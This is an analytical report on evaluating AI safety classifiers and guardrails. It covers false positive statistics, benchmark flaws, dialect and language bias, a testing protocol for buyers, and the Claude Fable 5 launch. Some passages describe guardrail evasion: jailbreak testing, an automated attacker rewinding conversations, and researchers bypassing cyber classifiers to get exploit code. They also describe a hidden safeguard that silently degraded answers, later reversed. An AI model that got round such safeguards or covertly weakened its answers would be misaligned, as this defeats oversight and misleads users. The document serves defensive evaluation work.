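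Some benchmarks count classifier blocks and model refusals together. *RefusalBench*, for example, records a refusal when the provider's content filter blocks a prompt. That makes sense for measuring what a biologist experiences, but nobody can calculate a classifier's false positive rate from the total. *OPIUM* (2026), which used part of FalseReject, graded each response as a direct refusal, safe partial compliance or full compliance. Partial compliance has no equivalent for a moderation classifier, because a classifier doesn't write a response.

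### Datasets the classifier already knows

A classifier can do well on a benign dataset because it has learned to recognise the dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) investigated this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely benign, including a collection of emails from the energy company Enron.

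If every Enron email in the training data is benign, a classifier can label the emails correctly from any feature that identifies them, such as their layout, without learning how they differ from an attack. Such features were easy to find. A simple classifier using a language model's activations identified the dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time.

Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts and tested them in two ways. Cross-validation, the usual method, splits all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the same datasets appear in training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

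For false positives the change could be much larger. When the training data included other Enron emails, the probe flagged 0.8% of the 4,000 in the test set. When it included none, the probe flagged 17.4% of a different sample of 10,000. The threshold was 0.5 for all of the benign datasets that Fomin left out:

| Dataset left out of training | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% |
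| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied requests) | 7.6% |
| Enron (emails) | 17.4% |

A new service's prompts are also data the classifier has never seen, and its developer can't know in advance whether the false positive rate will be closer to Dolly's or Enron's. Even the low rates may be slightly too low, because leaving out one dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin puts exact duplicates across datasets at 10.5%, all of them benign prompts. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies for the gap, and none closed it. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, acknowledges that public datasets may not represent production traffic.

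When a language model judges prompts without special training, its error rate also depends on how the developer words the instruction. Fomin tested four versions of the instruction with Llama 3.1 8B, running each on the same 10,054 prompts. Three of the datasets that supplied the prompts contained indirect prompt injections, hidden in emails or tool results, and three were benign.

| Instruction to the judge | Injections detected | False positive rate |
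|---|---|---|
| Basic wording | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack more than doubled detection and also reduced false positives, so an instruction that catches more attacks doesn't always flag more benign prompts. The analyst wording had an average false positive rate of 18.9%, but it flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca and 91.1% of the benign emails in another set. A team that tested the four instructions only on attacks would have picked the analyst wording and then blocked most benign emails like these.

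Fomin also tested two detectors trained specifically for prompt injection, both built on the same small language model. ProtectAI's had a false positive rate of 4.2% and Deepset's had 82.4%. Deepset's caught nearly every attack, but only because it flagged most inputs. Fomin converted whole conversations into plain text for this test, and an unfamiliar format may have caused some of the false positives.

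### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a classifier flags none of n benign prompts. If its true false positive rate is F, the chance of that happening is (1 − F)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives F ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 prompts, its rate is therefore at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. XSTest's 250 safe prompts can't bound the rate below 1.2%. One of the detectors in *HE-Guardrail* flagged none of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, so its true rate on such prompts could still be 0.3%, and where harmful prompts are rare, a rate like that can make most flags wrong.

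A single flag raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Platform 1 in the Unit 42 study blocked one prompt in 1,000, so its true rate could be nearly 0.5%. The difference between Platform 1 and Platform 2 is also uncertain. They blocked seven prompts between them, with no overlap. If both were equally likely to block a benign prompt, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would happen by chance one time in eight.

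The rule assumes that the prompts are independent. But 3,000 prompts from 300 people contain less information than 3,000 prompts from as many people, since one person tends to ask about the same things. A common correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of prompts per person and ρ measures how closely the classifier's errors on one person's prompts go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With ten prompts each and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 prompts count as only about 1,070, and a result of no flags bounds the rate at 0.28% instead of 0.1%. Collections that fill many templates with different words have the same problem.

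Fortunately, developers with live traffic don't have to label thousands of benign prompts. If the classifier flags a share q of all traffic, its precision is P and the base rate is π, then

F = q · (1 − P) / (1 − π).

When harmful prompts are rare, nearly all prompts are benign, so reviewing a random sample of the flags is enough to estimate the false positive rate. For example, a service with 200,000 prompts a day might get 1,000 flags. If reviewers check 300 of them and find that 240 are harmless, about 800 of the day's flags are false positives, for a rate of roughly 0.4%. The estimate is less reliable if the service already blocks flagged prompts, because some users will have stopped asking about topics that get blocked and others will have sent the same question repeatedly.

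### Who gets the false flags

An average can hide a group that gets false flags constantly. Suppose nurses send 2% of a service's benign prompts, and the classifier flags 10% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%,

which looks fine, but two thirds of the false flags fall on nurses.

The best-documented differences involve dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews this research. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when researchers told them the likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels. Another study found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts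 as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Current guardrails may have the same bias with prompts, but these studies can't establish that because they tested older classifiers on social media posts.

Differences between groups sometimes come from the test set. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used four language models to classify statements from HateCheck, a hate-speech test suite. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Wang and Song then compared only sentences identical except for the name of the group. For each sentence, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from the error for the group named. The excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

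Much of the original difference came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. They made up 8 of the model's 13 false positives on statements about Black people, and HateCheck includes them for only some groups. Comparing sentences that are identical except for the group named is the better test of whether a group's name triggers the flag. But people do use reclaimed slurs, so a developer who removed them from the test would miss a real problem. Training against identity-term bias, for example with sentence templates, wouldn't necessarily stop the model from flagging them.

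For languages, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems on HateCheck and its translations, eleven languages in all. The harmless statements were hard ones, such as replies that quote hate speech in order to oppose it. The harmful statements expressed hate without slurs or other obvious words. Some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard:

| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
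|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The classifier had its lowest false positive rate in Hindi, but it also missed more than three quarters of the hate speech in that language. It probably flagged fewer harmless statements because it processed Hindi less accurately. Qwen built the model to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it flags ordinary prompts. Two of the three researchers work for a moderation company, though they didn't test its product.

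Other tests suggest that a prompt's language can also increase false positives. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found significantly higher false positive rates in Turkish for seven agent guardrails, in German for five, and in French for none. For Swahili and Amharic, the average increase across five small general-purpose models was 0.9 percentage points. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) found that a non-Latin script alone raised the harm score. Changes to the training data reduced the effect, but it remained the main source of error across languages.

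Comparing many languages also exaggerates the differences between them. If ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and the test has 100 cases for each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 9.2 points on average, according to simulations by Sabadin and colleagues. With 400 cases per language, the average gap is 4.6 points. They recommend shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces. To have an 80% chance of detecting one language that does 10 points worse than the rest, a test needs about 200 cases per language. To detect a 5-point difference, it needs about 800.

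There is less evidence on professions, and it mostly concerns models' refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused harmless questions about criminal law more often when the user claimed legal authority, and it cites a similar result for authorised cybersecurity work. For classifiers, the clearest case is still Unit 42's code reviews. To check whether a classifier reacts to a claimed profession, a developer could send it the same few hundred benign prompts with and without a line such as "I'm a public defender" and compare the flags.

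## Measuring how much harmful content is caught

A classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, so developers also need to test recall. To do this, they run the classifier on a set of harmful items and count how many it flags. The result depends on who chose the items, who labelled them and which threshold the classifier used. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that OpenAI's endpoint had an F1 of 61.4 on one set of prompts, 37.8 on another and 12.1 on a third.

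### OpenAI's figures by category

In its developer document, OpenAI reports an AUPRC for each category, for text only:

| Family | General category | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 | minors 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 | graphic 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | intent 0.826, instructions 0.673 |
| harassment | 0.832 | threatening 0.637 |
| hate | 0.790 | threatening 0.711 |
| illicit | 0.747 | violent 0.725 |

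The document is dated 2 June 2026, but OpenAI ran these tests on public data when it released the model on 26 September 2024, so they don't cover almost two years of newer test sets.

To calculate an AUPRC, a tester lowers the threshold step by step until the classifier flags everything, and records precision and recall at each step. The AUPRC is the average precision over all levels of recall:

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

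where P(R) is the precision at recall R. A developer uses only one threshold, though, and classifiers with the same AUPRC can perform very differently there. Imagine two classifiers for threats, both with an AUPRC of about 0.64, and a test set in which threats are rare. Classifier A scores 64% of the threats above every benign message and the rest below nearly all of them. Classifier B is right in 64% of its flags at every threshold.

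A site that automatically deletes flagged posts and wants 90% of its deletions to be correct could use A and catch 64% of the threats, but it couldn't use B at all. A site with human reviewers that has to catch 95% of threats would prefer B, because A would need to flag almost every message to do so. OpenAI's score of 0.637 for threatening harassment could describe either classifier. Readers also can't infer the recall of OpenAI's own flag from that score, because the recall depends on an internal threshold.

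AUPRC tends to be lower when harmful items are rarer, so part of the gap between 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment may come from how common each is in the test data. OpenAI doesn't give the share of harmful items for each category.

AUPRC is most useful for comparing classifiers on the same test set. Kang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because many commercial services return no scores and nobody has shown that the others' scores are calibrated. Poor calibration shouldn't matter much, since AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores.

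### Fourteen guards and 79,331 samples

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 openly available classifiers and ranked them by recall. The table shows six of them and, for comparison, a rule that flags everything. The last column is calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
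|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 8 billion | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 7 billion | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| Flag everything | none | 100% | 54.7% | 100% |

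The paper's confusion matrices imply higher false positive rates (27% for Llama Guard, for example) for every guard except Qwen3Guard, but they contradict the paper's accuracy figures.

The test set has 35,938 benign samples, or 45% of the total. All of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentences from web pages, and none from a collection of ordinary chatbot requests. RealToxicityPrompts also supplies 31,583 of the 43,393 harmful samples. The rest come from BeaverTails, a set with human labels, and from two small sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

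The labels for RealToxicityPrompts are based on scores from Perspective, the older tool for scoring comments. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as harmful if its highest toxicity score was above 0.5. So for the 85% of samples that come from RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark measures how well a guard agrees with Perspective. At its recommended threshold, Perspective caught less than 3% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat.

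Most of these texts are also borderline. About 79% of the benign samples score between 0.3 and 0.5, and 57% of the harmful ones from the same source score between 0.5 and 0.6. A guard that flags 46% of such texts may flag far fewer ordinary messages. With the same verdicts, Qwen3Guard's precision would have been 97% if the researchers had set the cut-off at 0.3, and 34% if they had set it at 0.7. F1 peaks at 0.4 for all five of the top guards, although the researchers defend their cut-off of 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there.

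The label is also based on the average score of a sentence's opening and its continuation. If a harmless opening scores 0.2 and an abusive continuation scores 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the pair counts as harmful. The paper says it evaluated only prompts. If that means only the openings, some of the "misses" were harmless text that was correctly left unflagged.

Overall recall mostly reflects the largest source. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts, while the other four guards in the top five caught all of them. This barely affects its overall recall because those prompts make up less than 0.4% of the harmful samples. If the four sources were weighted equally, Nemotron Safety would rank first with 90% recall and Qwen3Guard sixth with 82%. Llama Guard's recall would double to 68%.

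Llama Guard missed 83% of what the researchers call implicit harm and 88% of profanity. As with the insults on Bluesky, Meta's list has no category for either. That explains the misses better than the researchers' suggestion that Llama Guard relies on keywords, since profanity is about the easiest thing to find with keywords. But missing categories can't be the full explanation, because Llama Guard also missed 67% of hate speech and 70% of sexual content, which Meta's list covers.

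### Is recall the critical metric?

Harsh and colleagues describe recall as the critical metric for safety, arguing that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging benign content. That may well be true of a single message, but it doesn't justify ranking classifiers by recall alone, because a rule that flags everything would rank first. That rule would also have a higher F1 (70.7) than eight of the fourteen guards.

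In Hu's tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, came close to flagging everything. It missed only 8% of harmful items, the second-lowest miss rate of the six general-purpose models, but it also flagged 85% of benign ones. The tests used equal numbers of harmful and benign items to expose this behavior, and the model's accuracy was 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Qwen3Guard ranks first because the ranking counts its "controversial" verdicts as harmful. If they counted as safe, it would rank tenth. Its recall would drop from 84.0% to 46.8%, while its precision would rise from 68.8% to 89.1% and its false positive rate would fall from 46% to about 7%.

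Whether the stricter setting is worth it depends on the traffic. Suppose a service receives a million messages, 1% of them harmful, and these error rates hold. The strict setting catches about 3,700 more harmful messages than the loose one and wrongly flags about 388,000 more benign ones, or 104 extra false positives for each extra catch. A service that screens for plans to attack a school might accept that ratio, but a dating app that screens for rude messages wouldn't.

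Comparing the guards at the same false positive rate is fairer. At a rate of about 7%, Qwen3Guard in its loose setting catches 46.8% of the harmful samples, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 24.9%. So the paper is right that a bigger guard can do worse, at least on these texts and with these labels, but recall at a stated false positive rate would have shown this better.

### Adding delay and cost

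In its June 2026 comparison with NVIDIA, which it calls exploratory, Artificial Analysis argues that a good guardrail benchmark should measure misses, false positives, delay and cost together. It charts recall, specificity and delay separately, and treats cost as a budget limit that can rule out the most accurate classifier.

Each classifier labeled 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written examples) and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the average of the three F1 scores. Equal weighting keeps ToxicChat from dominating the average, but it also makes one XSTest prompt count about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

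The three F1 scores aren't really comparable either, because about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 65 on ToxicChat and 86 on XSTest. The chart of recall against specificity avoids this problem, so it is more useful to a buyer than the headline score.

To measure delay, Artificial Analysis sent each classifier 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. It ran every classifier on its own servers except OpenAI's, which it timed through OpenAI's hosted service, so OpenAI's figure probably includes network time that the others don't. The test also didn't measure delay when hundreds of users write at once.

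When a classifier reads a policy, its score depends partly on how the tester worded that policy. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-safeguard a broad policy that exempts education, news and fiction, while Harsh and colleagues gave it a separate policy for each of their own harm categories. Its scores in the two tests can differ for that reason alone. NVIDIA makes several of the classifiers that Artificial Analysis compared, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It also published its prompts, so others can check the results.

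It recommends favouring specificity on social platforms, and recall in clinical tools and child safety services. Favouring recall makes sense for child safety, but it is harder to justify for a clinical tool, where harmless messages often mention overdoses and injuries. A classifier with high recall might flag too many of these messages to be usable.

### Domains and risk categories

Results on GuardSet-X, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built from the written policies of eight domains, show that an average score can hide large differences between categories and domains. On texts based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the guards was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. The smaller version of Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier, caught 86.0% of violations in finance but only 54.6% in code generation.

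Newer versions of Llama Guard don't improve in every category. From the first version to the fourth, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and F1 for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. But F1 for hate speech peaked at 77.7 with Llama Guard 3 and then fell to 73.4, so a platform that mainly worries about hate speech has reason to test an upgrade before installing it.

The main results table gives F1 and recall for each domain, but no false positive rates. Since Kang and colleagues wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful text, roughly half the texts in each domain should be benign. In that case

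false positive rate = 2R / F1 − 1 − R

where R is recall, with both R and F1 between 0 and 1. For the legal domain this gives:

| Guard | Recall | F1 | False positive rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.6% | 62.2 | 92% |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 74.3% | 80.2 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 56.6 | 67% |
| WildGuard | 63.8% | 76.4 | 3% |

Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall on legal texts of all 19 guards, but apparently only because it flags nearly everything. Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 65.8%, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's endpoint, but it seems to flag harmless legal texts as often as harmful ones. This may be because it has a category for specialized advice, and many harmless legal texts give or request advice.

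Most guards err towards flagging too little. On social media texts, average precision was 70.1% and average recall was 47.9%, a pattern Kang and colleagues describe as a conservative bias. Context helps somewhat, since in the coding and cybersecurity domains nearly all the guards they compared had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages.

### Whose rules and whose labels

Many apparent misses happen because the classifier and the test follow different rules. Hu found that ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items and attributed many of these misses to the classifier's policy, which covers only four types of harm. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the guards it compared, including ones that did well on general tests, struggled on a test built around the detailed rules of the gaming platform Roblox.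 Some had F1 scores below 30.

A low score of this kind is still relevant to a buyer whose rules resemble the test's. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, list the same mismatch as one of two reasons classifiers fail in use. The other is that traffic changes. They correct a classifier's verdicts with an extra layer fitted to the buyer's policy. They report that, in the best case, this layer caught 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed.

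The label "harmful" can refer to different things. WildGuard's dataset labels prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately. A response can start with a refusal and then give harmful help. When *CourtGuard* (2026) checked these labels against a single set of rules, many of the changed verdicts came from such responses or from different definitions of harm, and it doesn't count them simply as annotation mistakes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) tries to solve the problem by relabelling 32,460 samples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. This makes the labels consistent across datasets, but they may not match a buyer's policy.

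Some benchmark labels are doubtful. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a review of 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on public benchmarks. It attributes 731 (51.5%) to the label and 648 to the classifier, and considers the other 41 controversial. Zaratiana and colleagues also attribute a substantial share of their classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or debatable labels.

Both teams were evaluating their own product, and they looked for wrong labels among its apparent errors. A review limited to errors can only raise the score, because it leaves out the wrong labels that must also exist among the items counted as correct, and correcting those would lower it.

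Two teams may also use different tests under the same name. The ToxicChat test in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) has 2,853 human-labeled prompts. It counts both toxic prompts and jailbreaks as harmful, which brings the harmful share to 12.7%. The ToxicChat test that Artificial Analysis used has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. A classifier could get quite different scores on the two tests.

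### Practising on the test

Fomin's tests showed that classifiers do better on datasets they have trained on. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* shows how much this can raise an F1 score. It trained the same guard on three datasets in turn and tested each version on all three, with these F1 scores:

| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
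|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the dataset it was trained on, beating the next best by 6 to 13 points. Part of that advantage is legitimate, because each dataset has its own rules and the guard learned them. But a buyer will have different rules and traffic written by different people, so scores on datasets a version wasn't trained on are a better guide to how it will perform for them.

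Test items sometimes end up in the training data. Young (2025) tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, and all of them caught a smaller share of newly written adversarial prompts than of published ones. Young considers contamination a possible cause, but the new prompts may also have been harder, and there were only 145 of them.

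### Too much harmful content

Harmful content makes up about half of many test sets and far less of most real traffic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers labelled posts from Bluesky and judged only 2.7% of a random sample unsafe. Unlike precision, recall doesn't depend directly on this share, but it changes if the harmful items in the test are more blatant than what users write. That seems likely when researchers collect examples because they are harmful.

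Harmful posts that a classifier misses are hard to find in live traffic because they are rare. If a classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and 2.7% of all posts are harmful, only about one unflagged post in 180 is a miss. Finding 100 misses by random sampling would take around 18,000 labels. Choosing posts that are likely to be misses, as in active learning, takes fewer labels. In the Bluesky study, researchers judged 34.6% of a group of "near-moderated" posts unsafe, although Bluesky's own moderation had labelled none of them. But such a group doesn't represent all traffic, so testers can't use it to estimate overall recall unless they weight the results by each post's chance of selection.

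### A protocol for buyers and auditors

1. Write down what counts as harmful for the service, with borderline examples, and match each rule to the vendor's categories. Record the rules that have no match.
2. Collect harmful items from real traffic, including unflagged messages and user complaints, and add some new ones that the vendor has never seen. With 100 harmful items in a category, a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 by about 4.
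3. Have two people label every item without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and keep a record of their disagreements.
4. Add benign items from the same service, including harmless messages that resemble harmful ones.
5. Fix the model version, the settings and the wording of any policy before the test. In Hu's tests, merely swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the main direction of error in 4 of 12 cases.
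6. Set each classifier's threshold to the same false positive rate on one half of the data, then measure recall by category on the other half. If a classifier offers only a verdict, report its recall and false positive rate side by side.
7. Review a sample of the classifier's apparent errors and an equally large sample of its apparent successes, and correct the labels in both.
8. Convert the results into expected misses and false flags per day at the service's own base rate, and measure delay and cost at its busiest hour.
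9. Repeat the test with fresh items whenever the model, the policy or the traffic changes.

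## What happens after a flag, and what false positives cost

Even a carefully tested classifier will flag some harmless content. How serious each mistake is depends on what the application does next. The table shows the six most common responses, which a service can combine.

| Response | What a false positive costs | If the content really is harmful | Can the user see it and object? |
|---|---|---|---|
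| Log the flag | some of the user's privacy | nothing stops it | no |
| Warn the user | a moment's annoyance | a determined user carries on | yes, by ignoring the warning |
| Send it to a reviewer | staff time, and a delay if the content has to wait | the reviewer can stop it, perhaps too late | only if the service says so |
| Refuse | the answer | the user gets no help | yes, if the service takes complaints |
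| Use a fallback model | a weaker answer | the user gets the weaker model's help | only if the service announces the switch |
| Restrict the account | all use, including unrelated work | the user needs another account | yes, if there is an appeal |

Logging and review take up the service's storage and staff time. Users bear most of the burden of the other four, so a company that looks only at its own budget will tend to refuse requests rather than pay reviewers, at least until refused customers leave.

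Restricting accounts needs the most care, because even at a low error rate, false flags add up as a user sends more prompts. Suppose a service suspends anyone who gets three flags in a month, and its classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of benign prompts. If the errors are independent, this rule suspends about 0.1% of the harmless users who send 50 prompts a month and 76% of those who send 1,000. A rule based on the share of a user's prompts that get flagged would be fairer, especially if a person reviewed each case before suspension.

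A fallback (sending a flagged request to another, usually weaker, model) inconveniences a harmless user less than a refusal does, so the cost rule justifies a lower threshold. If a miss does 990 units of harm, a wrong refusal 10 and a wrong fallback 2, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.2%. The service then flags more requests, so harmless users may be no better off overall. The calculation also assumes that the weaker model's answers to harmful requests can't do any damage.

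### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose the fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards, some of which were lifted in Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The main worry was hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed vulnerability in the Windows kernel.

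The launch post describes classifiers for three subjects:

- The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and also the other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one compromised machine to the next.
- The biology and chemistry classifiers cover most requests in those fields. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, but Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough.
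- The distillation classifiers look for attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers on a large scale and training a competitor on them.

When one of the classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user. Opus 4.8 was a safe fallback because anyone could already use it directly, so a hacker whose request was flagged got nothing new.

The effect of a flag depended on how users reached the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document for both models, the switch was automatic in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps. Developers who used the main programming interface got a refusal by default, with a category explaining it. They could write their own fallback or ask Anthropic to apply one. If they did neither, a false positive left their customers without an answer.

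The classifiers seem to have worked well against misuse. In Anthropic's tests, with the fallback switched off, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, although no one tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, which would remove all the safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

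### Under 5% of sessions

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure counts every fallback, including the justified ones. It is therefore an upper limit on the total disruption, not a false positive rate.

The overall fallback rate may also hide large differences between users. If 4% of sessions concerned biology, chemistry or security, all of those sessions could fall back and the overall rate would still be under 5%.

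The figure is also hard to compare with Anthropic's earlier ones. The weapons classifiers Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have refused 0.05% of queries, whereas the Fable 5 figure is the share of sessions with at least one flagged query. If a session has 20 queries and the flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of queries. That would still be about five times the earlier rate, though the Fable 5 classifiers cover far more subjects.

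### "What is protein?"

Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the launch. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered it normally. According to IlSoftware.it, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards by using standard oncology terms. Some observers suspected that the classifiers also considered a user's earlier conversations and profile, but Anthropic hadn't published enough detail to settle this.

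Security specialists had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work in incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said that just asking for secure code led to a downgrade. He thought the system was "keyword based".

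Anthropic's other classifiers are trained models, but one trained to flag a whole subject will look to users much like a keyword filter. According to the launch post, the classifiers detect requests "related to" cybersecurity, which would include secure programming.

These anecdotes can't show how common the problem was, because people whose requests go through don't post about it. But they fit Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Under that policy, the flag on "What is protein?" was correct, just as the flags on locksmiths' lessons are correct under a careless definition.

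### The limit users couldn't see

A fourth restriction caused the most anger. The original system card described a safeguard against helping with "frontier LLM development" (building the most advanced language models). When Fable 5 detected such a request, it would give a worse answer without telling the user. Understanding AI quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling this "appalling" and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, calling it "shockingly hostile".

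Anthropic gave in on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch. Fortune (2026) said it had walked back a policy that covertly limited the model's use for AI research. Since then, flagged requests of this kind have visibly gone to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. The revised system card says the classifiers target work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chips, and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Anthropic says it targets this work to avoid speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

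False positives do much more harm when the intervention is hidden. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or the classifier wrongly flagged the request, so they have no decision to appeal and no reason to try another model. Anyone who benchmarks the model may publish a score that is too low. The developer is also worse off, because users don't report errors they can't see.

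One argument for secrecy is that an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. In one internal test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that restarted or rewound the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it, for up to 400 turns. A silently weakened answer would give such an attacker much less information. But the same argument applies at least as strongly to hacking and biological weapons, where Anthropic announced the fallback from the start, so it is hard to see why requests that would help a rival laboratory should call for more secrecy.

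### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cyber classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of probably benign ones, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

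The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, as any lower threshold would. It also limits what an attacker can get from a weak jailbreak. A jailbreak that moves a request slightly past the boundary reaches only content in the margin, which is very unlikely to be harmful. An attacker needs a much more effective jailbreak to get help with an actual attack.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

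Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledges that this leads to more flags on benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

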